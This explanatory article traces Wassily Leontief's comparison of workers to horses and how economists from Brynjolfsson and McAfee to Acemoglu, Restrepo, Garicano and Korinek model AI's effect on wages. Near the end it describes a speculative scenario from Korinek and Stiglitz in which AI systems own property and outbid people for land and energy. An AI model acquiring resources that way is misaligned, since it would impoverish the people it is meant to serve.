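# Wassily Leontief's comparison of workers to horses in the economics of AI

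## What did Leontief argue about horses, and how did Brynjolfsson and McAfee reply?

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the American economist Wassily Leontief (1906–1999) warned that computers could reduce the need for workers as tractors had reduced the need for horses. Leontief had won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for input-output analysis, a method of tracing what each industry buys from every other. His comparison, or the horse argument, is about what happens to the demand for human labor when machines can do mental as well as physical work. Economists writing about artificial intelligence (AI) still respond to it, and some include it in their models as a limiting case.

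A factor of production is any input used to make goods and services, such as labor, machines or land. Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines doing work that people used to do. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital and land. Unemployment and the labor share can move separately, so the labor share may fall even while everyone has a job. A family with no wages may still live well if it owns enough machines.

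The standard reply to fears of technological unemployment is that they rest on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so every job a machine takes is gone for good. If machines make a product cheaper, people buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and somebody has to make what they buy. History mostly supports this reply. Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* reports that the farm share of the American workforce fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, without a matching rise in unemployment. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) explain that the machines of the early nineteenth century did not impoverish workers in the end because they could replace only a limited number of human activities, they created work for mechanics, supervisors and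 accountants, and new products opened whole sectors that economists of the time had not imagined. Leontief knew this history, but he thought machines would soon be able to replace much more than a limited number of human activities.

### Muscle first, then mind

Leontief made the argument most fully in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), the record of a National Academy of Engineering symposium. The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) has reposted the text. He granted that the first industrial revolution was good for workers. Engines took over physical exertion, but people had to guide the new machines, and this took more thought as the machines became more intricate. Labor therefore became a more important factor of production, and competition turned the rising demand for it into rising real wages. Families took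 part of the gain as free time, which Leontief called voluntary technological unemployment. The average American work week fell from over 70 hours to 42 in the century before the Second World War.

Leontief argued that mental work had saved workers when engines replaced them in physical work, but that computers were now replacing them in mental work too. Computers already did calculations that no human mind could manage, much as a bulldozer moves earth that no team of draft animals could. A machine could in principle replace any worker who did a job "by following specific instructions". He concluded that the role of people as "the most important factor of production" was "bound to diminish", just as tractors had first reduced and then ended the role of horses in farming.

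Many economists held that a worker who loses a job in one industry must be able to find one in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief answered that one could say the same of horses, and it would be false, because the horses that lost their work in transport and farming had no other productive use. This counterexample is enough to show that no law of economics guarantees re-employment to a factor of production. It doesn't show that workers will fail to find other work. For that Leontief needed evidence about trends, and his case there was weaker. He saw two opposite processes in the employment figures. Consumers were spending more of their income on services, which created jobs, while computers displaced labor within those same services. He argued that the first process had to slow down once services made up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, and that the second would then prevail.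 But he admitted that nobody could interpret the figures properly without a much more detailed study of the displacement, so his evidence didn't justify the words "bound to".

### Oats and wages

In the best-known passage of the 1983 text, Leontief argued that accepting less pay would not protect workers' jobs for long. An employer who cuts wages can put off buying a machine for a while, just as a farmer could put off buying a tractor by cutting his horses' oats.

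The reasoning is easy to write down. Let *f* be the daily cost of keeping a horse and *a* the acres it plows in a day, and let *F* and *A* be the same quantities for a tractor. The farmer keeps the horse as long as

*f* / *a* ≤ *F* / *A*.

Cutting the oats lowers *f* and delays the horse's replacement. But engineers keep raising *A*, without any limit that Leontief could see, so the right-hand side keeps falling. The left-hand side has a floor, because a horse needs a certain ration to live and pull, so the inequality eventually fails. He thought there was even less room for cuts with people, and that such cuts were politically sensitive. Whether wages could sink below the cost of living is a separate problem, which later economists have modeled. The inequality covers only one job, so it shows when the farmer stops plowing with horses, but not whether the horse, or the worker, has something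 else worth doing.

Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, had already used horses to challenge another source of comfort, labor productivity statistics, which divide output by the number of workers or hours. He wrote that if a constant harvest is divided by the shrinking number of horses on farms, the "productivity" of horses rises steadily while tractors are replacing them, and the productivity of tractors appears to fall. The same was happening in telephone exchanges, where handling a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand switchboard operators thirty years earlier and took only a few dozen by 1979. Output per operator would be highest when one operator remained, and would become infinite when she was discharged. Measured productivity can therefore rise whether a factor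 of production is becoming more valuable or disappearing altogether.

### If horses could vote

Leontief did not think that people had to share the fate of horses. "Human beings are not horses; they can reason," he wrote in the 1979 article, and in a democracy they can also vote. In the 1983 text he wrote that the market, left alone, would deal with unneeded workers as it had dealt with unneeded horses. He joked that if horses had been able to join the Republican or the Democratic Party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed animals out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes at length a newsletter piece from April 1983 in which Leontief wrote that getting rid of horses caused no political trouble "since horses don't vote".

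Leontief could be blunter with journalists. Alexander (1983), in *The New Economy*, a cover story for Time, quoted him as saying "Human workers will go the way of the horse," alongside a former French finance minister's retort, "Nonsense. People can adjust, unless they're asses." Just before the horse remark, Leontief had called for longer vacations, shorter hours and the sharing of available jobs, which suggests he didn't expect human work to disappear entirely.

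Leontief consistently proposed shorter working hours and income support. The work week had stopped shrinking in the mid-1940s, at about 42 hours, and he wanted the decline to resume, along with earlier retirement and longer schooling, so that people would share the remaining work instead of some working full time and others not at all. Shorter hours would reduce paychecks, but raising hourly wages to compensate would lead employers to buy machines faster. In the 1983 text he therefore proposed leaving wages to the market and supplementing incomes by extending programs such as Social Security and unemployment insurance. He did not expect more investment to help much, because each new job required increasing amounts of it. He estimated that creating one job had taken $10,000 of investment twenty years earlier, took $20,000 in 1979 and would take $50,000 or more twenty years later. A member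 of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and employed fewer than fifty men per shift.

Leontief did not want to hold back the machines either. He called favoring labor-intensive methods over better ones "Luddite medicine," after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Even a critic of his economics conceded in *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* that nobody could fairly call him a Luddite.

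At the end of the 1983 text, Leontief wrote that creative imagination was the one human faculty that machines seemed unable to replace, and that art, science and entrepreneurship all depended on it. This did not soften his forecast about employment, because he thought only a few outstanding people could sell their imagination, while everyone else would use it in private to fill their free time.

### A quotation from the wrong decade

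One of the most quoted lines in this debate, "Labor will become less and less important," often carries the wrong date. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, attributed it to "Machines and Man", an article Leontief wrote for Scientific American in 1952. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) corrected the source to an interview in Charlotte Curtis's column "Machines vs. Workers" in the New York Times of February 8, 1983. (Their own answer to Leontief is that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in the new tasks that technology creates.) The summary of the 1952 article on the contents page of Scientific American's September 1952 issue doesn't mention horses. It is about whether industry can afford automatic control and whether automatic control will cause widespread technological unemployment. The date matters for judging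 Leontief because, if he had announced the decline of labor in 1952, he would have been wrong for the whole postwar boom. In 1983 he was looking at word processors and an unemployment rate above 10 percent.

In 1979 Leontief himself mistakenly credited John Stuart Mill with first denying and later admitting that machines could reduce the demand for labor. Mokyr and colleagues attribute that change of mind to David Ricardo, who announced it in 1821, and they quote Mill as doubting that improvements were "often, if ever, injurious, even temporarily" to workers as a whole.

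Leontief's 1983 forecast turned out badly if it is read as a forecast of ever-higher unemployment. Conversable Economist lists several periods since then when the American unemployment rate was 5.5 percent or lower, in the late 1980s, the mid-1990s, the mid-2000s and from 2015, and notes that Leontief said very little about new industries. Income inequality, which had also worried him, did grow. Three or four decades of high employment are weaker evidence against his comparison than they seem, though, because horses also stayed in demand for a long time before machines replaced them.

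### Sixty good years for horses

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at MIT, published *The Second Machine Age* in 2014, and Acemoglu and Restrepo cite it first among works that raise the fear of labor becoming redundant. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, a 2015 essay for Foreign Affairs, Brynjolfsson and McAfee addressed Leontief's argument directly. They began by strengthening his case. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even though the telegraph put the Pony Express out of business and the railroad replaced the stagecoach. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960.

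They call this a decline of nearly 88 percent. From 21 million it would be about 86 percent, so they must be counting from a later and higher peak. The Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* puts the peak at about 26 million working horses in 1910. The timing matters more than the exact total. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, most American farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no horses or mules. Ten years later the horse population was 70 percent below its peak. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode treat the shift to tractors as a problem of replacing capital and find that it was much faster than historians had thought. That makes sense of the long overlap, since a farmer with a sound team had already paid for it. The remaining horses also did less work, so anyone judging the horse's prospects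 by a head count would have noticed the decline late. Csorba reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that the average horse-drawn machine covered far less than half as many acres in 1956 as in 1941.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee remark that an economist in 1900 might have dismissed worries about the horse as a "lump of equine labor fallacy". Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* makes the same point more sharply. The argument that cheaper goods free up spending, which then creates work for whoever the machines displaced, applies just as well to horses earning their oats and apples, yet horses still lost their work. The argument must therefore be incomplete, and if workers are safer than horses, it must be because they differ from horses in some way.

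### What people have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that Leontief "missed a number of important differences" between people and horses. They first considered and rejected the old argument that human wants have no limit, because demand for transportation grew enormously in the twentieth century without creating much work for horses. They argued instead that some wants can be satisfied only by other people. Audiences go to the theater to see human ability, regulars come back to a bar for the hospitality, and patients form a bond with a therapist. In such cases the customer is paying partly for the person, so a better machine is no substitute.

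This protects wages, and it's the only protection on their list that doesn't depend on what machines can do. How much labor it can support is less clear. Horses had a similar market, since people who want to ride want a horse and not a tractor. That market survived after horses stopped pulling plows, but it never employed close to 20 million animals. People want one another's company more than a horse's, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves said there was "a real possibility" that demand for such work, together with work that machines could not yet do, would be too small in the long run.

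That second kind of work was their next difference between people and horses. No robot in 2015 could sort a bowl of coins as well as an average child or clear a table as well as a busboy. They thought the human lead might be even greater in mental work, because people had far better common sense, could set goals and work out how to reach them, and in most fields were better at finding useful new ideas. They expected all this to hold for "at least the next decade". They were right about employment, since machines had not taken over from human labor by 2025. But by the end of 2026, AI systems can plan toward a goal and have new ideas. They have proved conjectures that defeated mathematicians for generations, and they often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. This also weakens Leontief's exception for creative imagination. Robots have improved more slowly,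 so people keep more of their lead in manual work. An advantage of this sort protects wages only while it lasts, and horses lost their advantages over early tractors as engineers improved the machines.

The remaining differences concern ownership and power. People, unlike horses, can own capital, so a family that loses its wages to robots can live on the profits of robots if it holds shares in them. In a 1982 Scientific American essay, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Leontief described a prosperous Iowa farm family. Its wage income, at the going hourly rate, was probably not much higher than fifty years earlier and perhaps lower, but its standard of living had risen a great deal because of what it earned on its machinery. Leontief considered the shift painless because the same family received both incomes. He compared a society in which most people own little to Adam and Eve back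 in the garden, with every good provided without work but no wages to buy it. Until new income policies arrived, he wrote, "everyone would starve in Paradise." Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog, objects that even the farm was not a painless case. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25 or 30 percent to 2 or 3 percent in those fifty years, and roughly nine in ten of that family's neighbors had to leave farming.

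Brynjolfsson and McAfee acknowledge this difficulty, citing Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5 percent of total wealth, and an estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. Their model for a remedy is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays each eligible resident a yearly dividend from the state's oil revenue. The 2014 dividend was $1,884, about an eighth of a year's full-time pay at the federal minimum wage. A "robot dividend" would have to be many times larger to replace wages.

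Alaskans set up the fund by a vote of two to one, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee use this to argue that people, unlike horses, can vote. Leontief supposedly missed this difference, but he had made the point himself. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote his 1983 text on the diminishing role of humans but leave out the voting horses that appear a few pages later. All three agree that voters can protect incomes by taxing the owners of machines and paying everyone else. These payments don't make an hour of labor worth more to an employer. Economically, a person living on them is like one of the 20 million horses Leontief imagined at pasture, but with a say in the size of the payments.

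Voters can prop up wages by keeping machines out, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected some legislatures to try this, with driverless cars, for instance. Leontief thought it would do more harm than good, because the country would give up the extra output that could have paid for the transfers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can revolt if voting fails. Mokyr and colleagues count the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, in which English farm workers attacked the new threshing machines, among the few cases where political action slowed mechanization. They judge that the rioters were at least as angry about cheap migrant labor.

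## Do new tasks protect workers in a way they did not protect horses?

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, and his frequent co-author Pascual Restrepo reply to Leontief with an argument about wages rather than dividends or votes. In a 2016 column, they wrote that people have a comparative advantage "in new and more complex activities" and that horses did not. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do that task than anyone else would, even if someone else is better at every task.

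A task here is a unit of work that an employer can assign to a person or a machine, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Demand for labor falls when machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect) and rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). In the late nineteenth century, the railroad replaced the stagecoach and cranes replaced dock workers, but the new machines also created work for the machinists, conductors and modern managers needed to repair, run and finance them. Acemoglu and Restrepo think Leontief's forecast failed because new tasks had kept pace with automation. They describe the labor market as a race between automation and new tasks, which workers can lose if automation moves faster.

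### How the model works

The model first appeared in a working paper, *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), and in its final form in 2018. Imagine all tasks laid out along a line, from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. At any time the economy uses only the tasks between *N* − 1 and *N*, so the stretch in use always has length 1. Machines can do the tasks up to a point *I*, and only people can do the ones beyond it. If firms use machines wherever machines are able to do the work, labor keeps a share of tasks equal to

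*N* − *I*.

Suppose *N* = 10 and *I* = 9.4. Tasks run from 9 to 10, and machines do 0.4 of them while people do 0.6. If engineers raise *I* to 9.6, people keep only 0.4. If new tasks then raise *N* to 10.2, tasks run from 9.2 to 10.2, and people are back at 0.6 without having taken any tasks back from machines. The oldest tasks, between 9 and 9.2, which machines had been doing, have dropped out of use.

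The effect on wages is easiest to see in a simple case where each task always receives the same share of total spending. Labor's share of income then equals its share of tasks, and the wage is

*w* = (*N* − *I*) × *Y* / *L*,

where *Y* is output and *L* is the number of workers. Automation in the example cuts *N* − *I* from 0.6 to 0.4, so the wage falls unless output grows by more than half. How much output grows depends on how much the machines save. A machine that does the work at a tenth of the cost may save enough. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker takes the task away and adds almost nothing to output, so there is little new demand for the work people still do. In most earlier models better technology always raised wages, which made it hard for economists even to state Leontief's worry. Acemoglu was still making this point about AI in June 2026, when he told Fortune (2026)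 that big productivity gains from automation are possible but harder to get than people presume.

In the full model, *N* and *I* move because firms pay for whichever kind of invention brings more profit. This creates a self-correcting force. Automation holds down the cost of labor, so the next machine would save less and a new task for people would cost less to carry out. Research therefore shifts from automation toward new tasks until *N* and *I* advance at the same speed and labor's share stops falling. In a plain-language brief on the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo say there is "no guarantee" that this force is strong enough.

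They argue that this mechanism restores the old balance only if inventing new tasks is still as easy, relative to inventing machines, as it used to be. If automation has permanently become the easier kind of research, the economy settles at a lower labor share. Firms may also automate too much, because many employers pay more than the least their workers would accept, for instance to keep good staff. A firm that automates saves this premium, but society as a whole saves nothing.

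In the worst case, which is the one Leontief had in mind, firms automate every task. Acemoglu and Restrepo state in the abstract of their 2018 paper that this happens if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to wages. Inventing a new task for people no longer pays, because a machine doing the older version of the work is cheaper. They call this Leontief's "horse equilibrium". Their model therefore includes the horse argument as one possible outcome rather than refuting it, and which outcome occurs depends on quantities that have to be measured.

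### Counting new tasks

Nobody can observe *N* directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used new job titles as a stand-in. They took the share of new titles within each of 330 American occupations from data compiled by the economist Jeffrey Lin. In 2000, about 70 percent of software developers held a title that was new. Management analyst was a new title in 1980 and radiology technician in 1990. They compared each occupation's share of new titles at the start of a decade with its growth afterward. In the 2016 version, with data up to 2007, an occupation with 10 percentage points more new titles grew about 5 percent faster over the next ten years. The United States added roughly 50 million jobs from 1980 to 2015, and in the 2018 version they associate about 60 percent of those jobs with the extra growth of occupations that had new titles.

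That last figure may overstate how much new tasks added to employment. It uses occupations without new titles as its baseline, but many of the people software firms hired would otherwise have worked somewhere else. An occupation may also split into specialties because it is growing, in which case hiring produces the new titles. The correlation does show that many people found work in occupations with many recent tasks, which is more than Leontief expected.

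Acemoglu and Restrepo's second attempt, *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), was less comforting. They measured the change in labor's share of income in each American industry that wages and capital costs could not explain, and attributed it to changes in how tasks were divided between workers and machines. They counted a fall in this remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labor by 0.48 percent a year, and reinstatement nearly offset this by raising it 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up to 0.70 percent a year and reinstatement slowed to 0.35 percent, a difference that adds up to a loss of about 10 percent of labor demand over the thirty years.

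These figures are inferences from payroll and income data, not counts of tasks. If an industry automated some work and created other work in the same five years, the data show only the net change, and a rise in monopoly profits could look like automation. Taken at face value, though, the figures are hard to reconcile with the self-correcting force, since faster automation should have made new tasks more profitable and brought more of them. Instead, new tasks became scarcer for three decades, even before AI systems could write a paragraph. Either the correction is very slow or research into automation has become easier than research that creates new tasks.

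### Is AI creating new tasks?

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could create new tasks for workers, but that companies mostly use it for other purposes. They consider only technology that creates new tasks to be unambiguously good for workers. Even a tool that makes people more productive can hurt some of them, for instance by letting novices do what experts used to charge for. They call AI's potential to enable new tasks and extend human judgment "currently underexploited", and they blame the incentives of firms and developers, path dependence and an ideology that favors automation. According to the 2016 column, the market tended to restore the balance unless something had changed in how people invent. Ten years later, Acemoglu and his co-authors propose nine policy directions to encourage the creation of new tasks, including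 tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise.

In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), a July essay that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in October, Acemoglu expects AI to be able to replace people fully in less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. He would like to see tools that help workers, such as one that predicts which pupils will struggle so that the teacher can help them. He thinks AI's impressive results in programming come from laboratory settings with clear contexts, but that explanation no longer fits the long software projects that AI systems now complete. The 5 percent figure forecasts only how far *I* will move, and it would reassure workers much more if he also estimated *N*.

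AI has created some new work. A report quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion lists data annotators, who label material for AI models and judge their answers, and "forward-deployed" engineers, who adapt the models for customers. It also cites a LinkedIn estimate that American data centers created nearly half a million jobs between 2023 and 2025. Advertised wages for installation and maintenance jobs there are about 40 percent higher than for similar work elsewhere. Half a million jobs is about 0.3 percent of American employment, so the effect is real but small. Acemoglu wants AI that lets workers offer things they could not offer before, and he would probably not count most of this new work. His example in the Fortune interview was podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

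### Horses had new tasks too

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume rather than derive the human advantage in new tasks. In their model, people are more productive the further along the line a task lies, and no machine can do a task when it first appears. With these assumptions, new tasks are bound to help labor. Both assumptions were reasonable for the steam engine and the mainframe computer. But Leontief's point was that machines able to do mental work might be different, and a model that assumes the human advantage can't be used to test that.

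The claim that horses lacked any such advantage is also too strong. In Britain, early railways seemed likely to put an end to working horses. *A horse-drawn society?* (richardjohnbr, 2008), a history blog post, recounts that 29 coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one three years later. A leading coach owner spoke of "annihilation". Doncaster, a staging town on the coach road, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845.

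But trains went only as far as the station, and only horses could take people and goods to the door. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, whose work the blog draws on, wrote that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". Cheap long-distance transport brought far more people and goods to the stations, and every load needed a horse at each end. The number of horses pulling freight in Britain rose from 161,000 in 1851 to 702,000 in 1901, and the number in commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 to 464,000. Horses also became more expensive. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type five years later, 23 percent more. The coach magnate George Sherman had predicted in 1839 that the new omnibuses and cabs would employ as many horses as ever, and he was right for the rest of the century.

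In the model's terms, the railway pushed *I* forward by taking over long-distance haulage and *N* forward by creating short-distance haulage, in which horses had the advantage. For about fifty years, the reinstatement effect was larger than the displacement effect. Anyone who had counted new kinds of horse work in 1901, as Acemoglu and Restrepo later counted job titles, would have found many. The railway companies owned 27,826 working horses at the peak in 1913, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. By 1945 they owned 9,077, and the last one retired in 1967. Like those horses, the electricians who wire data centers today do work that a new machine created but could not do itself.

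Acemoglu and Restrepo can fairly answer that horses' new work differed from their old work only in where they did it. It was all pulling, so an engine could do nearly all of it once engineers had built one small and cheap enough for the street. People have moved between very different kinds of work, from plowing to bookkeeping to writing software, and no single machine could do them all. I think workers differ from horses more in their versatility than in the newness of their tasks. That versatility protects wages for as long as people learn new kinds of work faster than machines do.

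How much labor keeps depends on how long it takes before machines can do each new task. Suppose new tasks push *N* forward by 0.05 a year and machines can do each task 12 years after it appears. Then *I* trails *N* by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, and labor keeps the 0.6 of the earlier example indefinitely. If the delay is only two years, labor keeps 0.1, even though new tasks appear just as fast. To get back to 0.6, new tasks would have to appear six times as fast. A count of new job titles doesn't measure this delay. The delay is also what a general-purpose AI system seems most likely to change, because one system can be good at many kinds of mental work, and engineers don't need to build a new machine for each.

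### Garicano's race between problems and compute

The economist Luis Garicano's version of the argument works even if AI knows more than most people. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) opens by asking when humans become horses. Garicano answers that the usual reasoning, that there is no reason to hire a person if AI is cheaper, looks at one job at a time and leaves out what will be scarce once AI is everywhere. He builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which all work consists of solving problems, and a solved problem is worth 1. AI working alone solves a fraction *z* of the problems it attempts. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems.

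If there are more problems than AI has the compute to attempt, compute has a price. Even a person who knows less than the AI is then worth paying, because each problem that person solves saves some compute. If there is more compute than the problems require, and AI can work without humans, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job. The income goes to whoever controls the scarce problems, and the few people who know more than the AI handle the problems it can't solve.

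So the outcome turns on whether worthwhile problems multiply as fast as compute. Garicano lets firms create new ones at a cost *C* each. He describes *C* as the cost of packaging a messy need into a clear task: specifying the job, finding the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. As long as *C* is less than *z*, firms keep creating problems until compute is scarce again, and its price is

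*r* = *z* − *C*.

With *z* = 0.8 and a cost of creating a new problem of *C* = 0.3, compute costs 0.5 and people have work. If *C* rises to 0.9, creating a problem costs more than an AI attempt at it is worth, so firms stop creating them. Workers are displaced as horses were only if AI is autonomous, there is more compute than the existing problems can use, and new problems cost too much to create.

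Garicano uses radiology as an example of work protected by AI's lack of autonomy. Demand for radiologists and their pay were at record highs in 2025, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks a year later. Garicano argues that each case still needs a person because real cases vary and somebody has to bear the liability. When compute is abundant but every problem needs a person, all the income goes to labor, although the pay gap between experts and everyone else narrows. This protection rests partly on law and custom, so it may outlast the technical reasons for it, but legislators could also remove it.

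I find the rest of the argument less reassuring than Garicano does. He assumes that *C* stays constant however many problems firms create, which amounts to assuming an endless supply of problems that are equally cheap to package. If the easy problems run out, *C* rises toward *z* and the price of compute falls toward zero. Even where his result holds, it guarantees only that wages stay above zero. An hour of a horse's pulling still had some value in 1950, because there was plenty to haul and trucks and fuel cost money, but for most horses that value no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

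## Could human wages fall below the cost of living?

Economists often answer Leontief by pointing to comparative advantage. However good machines become, they argue, people will be relatively best at something. Mokyr and colleagues, for instance, write that "most workers will still have useful tasks to perform" as robots improve. Horses had a comparative advantage too, but the work they were relatively best at came to earn less than their subsistence cost, the amount needed to keep a horse, or a worker, alive and able to work.

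### What the horse's advantage was worth

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, by an economist who posts on the forum LessWrong as Tim H., uses a horse and a tractor as an example of comparative advantage. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles, so it is better at both jobs. But a horse gives up only 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it plows, while a tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing.

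Suppose a farmer has one of each and three acres to plow, and can rent out any spare capacity for haulage. A tractor that plows all three acres has time left for 20 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor has time for 30. The horse's day is worth 10 ton-miles, twice what it could haul itself. If *p* is the price of a ton-mile and *f* the daily cost of the horse, the farmer keeps the horse as long as

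10 × *p* ≥ *f*.

Suppose a horse costs 60 cents a day to keep and hauls 10 ton-miles a day. When haulage sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in a dollar, which more than covers its cost. When tractors and trucks have pushed the price down to 5 cents, it brings in 50 cents, and the farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it. The horse does as much work as before and still has its comparative advantage. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point, that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that horses "won't get sent to glue factories".

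Better tractors don't necessarily hurt the horse. If engineers doubled the tractor's haulage and left its plowing unchanged, the acre the horse plows would free the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10, which would make up for a halved price. The effect on the horse depends on whether the price of haulage falls faster than the tractor's haulage grows, and on how *f* changes. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors don't need it, but horses still lost their jobs. Tim H. suspects that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, stayed high. He concedes that AI could lower the human cost of living more broadly than tractors lowered the horse's, which would weaken the comparison. Housing is a likely exception because it needs land.

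### When machines compete for land

Land is central to the best-known model of how AI could impoverish workers, which Korinek and Stiglitz presented in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (a 2017 working paper that became a book chapter in 2019). They don't mention Leontief or horses, but they share his reasoning, since they ask what happens to the pay of a factor of production once machines can replace it.

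Korinek and Stiglitz begin by asking when a new technology can leave everyone better off. If people could insure themselves before knowing whether they would be inventors or workers, the winners would automatically compensate the losers. Nobody sells such insurance, so compensation has to come from redistribution. Everyone can gain if redistribution is cheap enough, but some people must lose if it wastes too much output. If markets work badly, everyone can lose. Korinek and Stiglitz offer this as one reading of the Great Depression, in which better farming drove down crop prices, farmers who were ruined could not borrow to move to the cities, and city workers lost their rural customers.

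New technology redistributes income in two ways. Innovators may earn more than their inventions cost them, especially if they hold a patent. The technology also changes wages, rents and the return on capital, which moves income between people who had no part in inventing it. The horse argument concerns this second kind of redistribution.

In the model, people supply *H* units of labor and machines supply *M*. Firms combine both with an amount *K* of capital to produce output *Y*:

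*Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*).

Because total labor is the sum of human and machine labor, a machine can replace a person in any job, and both earn the same wage. Each added machine lowers that wage. The owners of capital gain what the existing labor force loses, plus the machine's own contribution to output.

A hypothetical economy shows how much land matters. It has 100 workers, 100 units of capital and 100 plots of land. Labor earns 40 percent of income, capital 40 percent and land 20 percent. Machines then raise the total supply of labor 32-fold.

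| | Output | Wage | Rent of a plot | Plots one wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Machines arrive | 400 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1/16 |
| Capital also grows 32-fold | 1,600 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 1/16 |
| Land could grow 32-fold too | 3,200 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |

Wages collapse at first because there is too little capital, then partly recover as investment adds more. If people could produce every input, wages would recover completely, although workers' share of income would be tiny. But nobody can produce more land, so the economy ends up with the outcome in the third row, where output is sixteen times as high and the wage has halved. Workers who have to rent a home are even worse off. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the rich to take the best urban locations and workers to face longer commutes.

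Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy is to tax the fixed resource. In the third row, the 100 human workers have lost 20 units of pay in total, while landowners' rents have risen from 20 to 320. A tax of one-sixteenth on rents would replace the lost pay, and it would not discourage production because the supply of land is fixed. Full compensation would cost more, since the tax would not make housing affordable again. Taxing windfalls on existing capital works the same way only if the government can tell old capital from new, because a tax on new capital deters investment. If direct transfers are impossible, they suggest combining changes in patent terms with a capital tax. All of these measures need political support, and they warn that increasingly rich innovators may use their money to resist redistribution.

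Without a remedy, wages could fall below the cost of living. People who cannot feed themselves on their pay cannot keep working, so employers would have no use for even the cheapest workers, and unemployment would result. Leontief saw the same minimum cost of labor in the horse's ration of oats.

Korinek and Stiglitz end with a more speculative case, in which AI systems own property and buy resources for themselves. It resembles Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population grows until it presses on the food supply, except that the growing population consists of machines. Machines get cheaper to make every year, while children don't get cheaper to raise. The machines bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford enough. The human population might then shrink without starvation, because people who could not give children the space and education they wanted would have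 too few to replace themselves. Horses declined in a similarly quiet way. Olmstead and Rhode found that only 6 percent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

Because people start out owning the land, Korinek and Stiglitz consider forbidding them to sell it to machines, or paying them an income that rises with resource prices. Both ideas assume that very capable AI systems would respect human property rights.

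### Rising wages before a collapse

A century of rising wages does not rule out a fall below the cost of living. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. They divide work into elementary tasks that never change, and machines take over the simplest first. A seemingly new job, such as writing prompts for AI systems, only recombines old tasks, so their model lacks the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 model.

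As in that model, automation raises output but crowds workers into fewer tasks. Suppose there are 10 units of capital per worker. When machines do half the tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of capital and each human task gets only 2 units of labor, so labor is scarce and earns a premium. When machines do 10 of every 11 tasks, each automated task gets 11 units of capital and each human task gets 11 units of labor. The premium disappears, and another worker is worth no more than another machine, even though only people can do the remaining tasks.

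In this calibration, wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks and then abruptly drop by about 85 percent. With only one unit of capital per worker, labor stops being scarce when machines do half the tasks, so investment can postpone the drop. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation and investment that workers can lose even if full automation never comes. In one simulation, wages collapse after a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, but they start growing again around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

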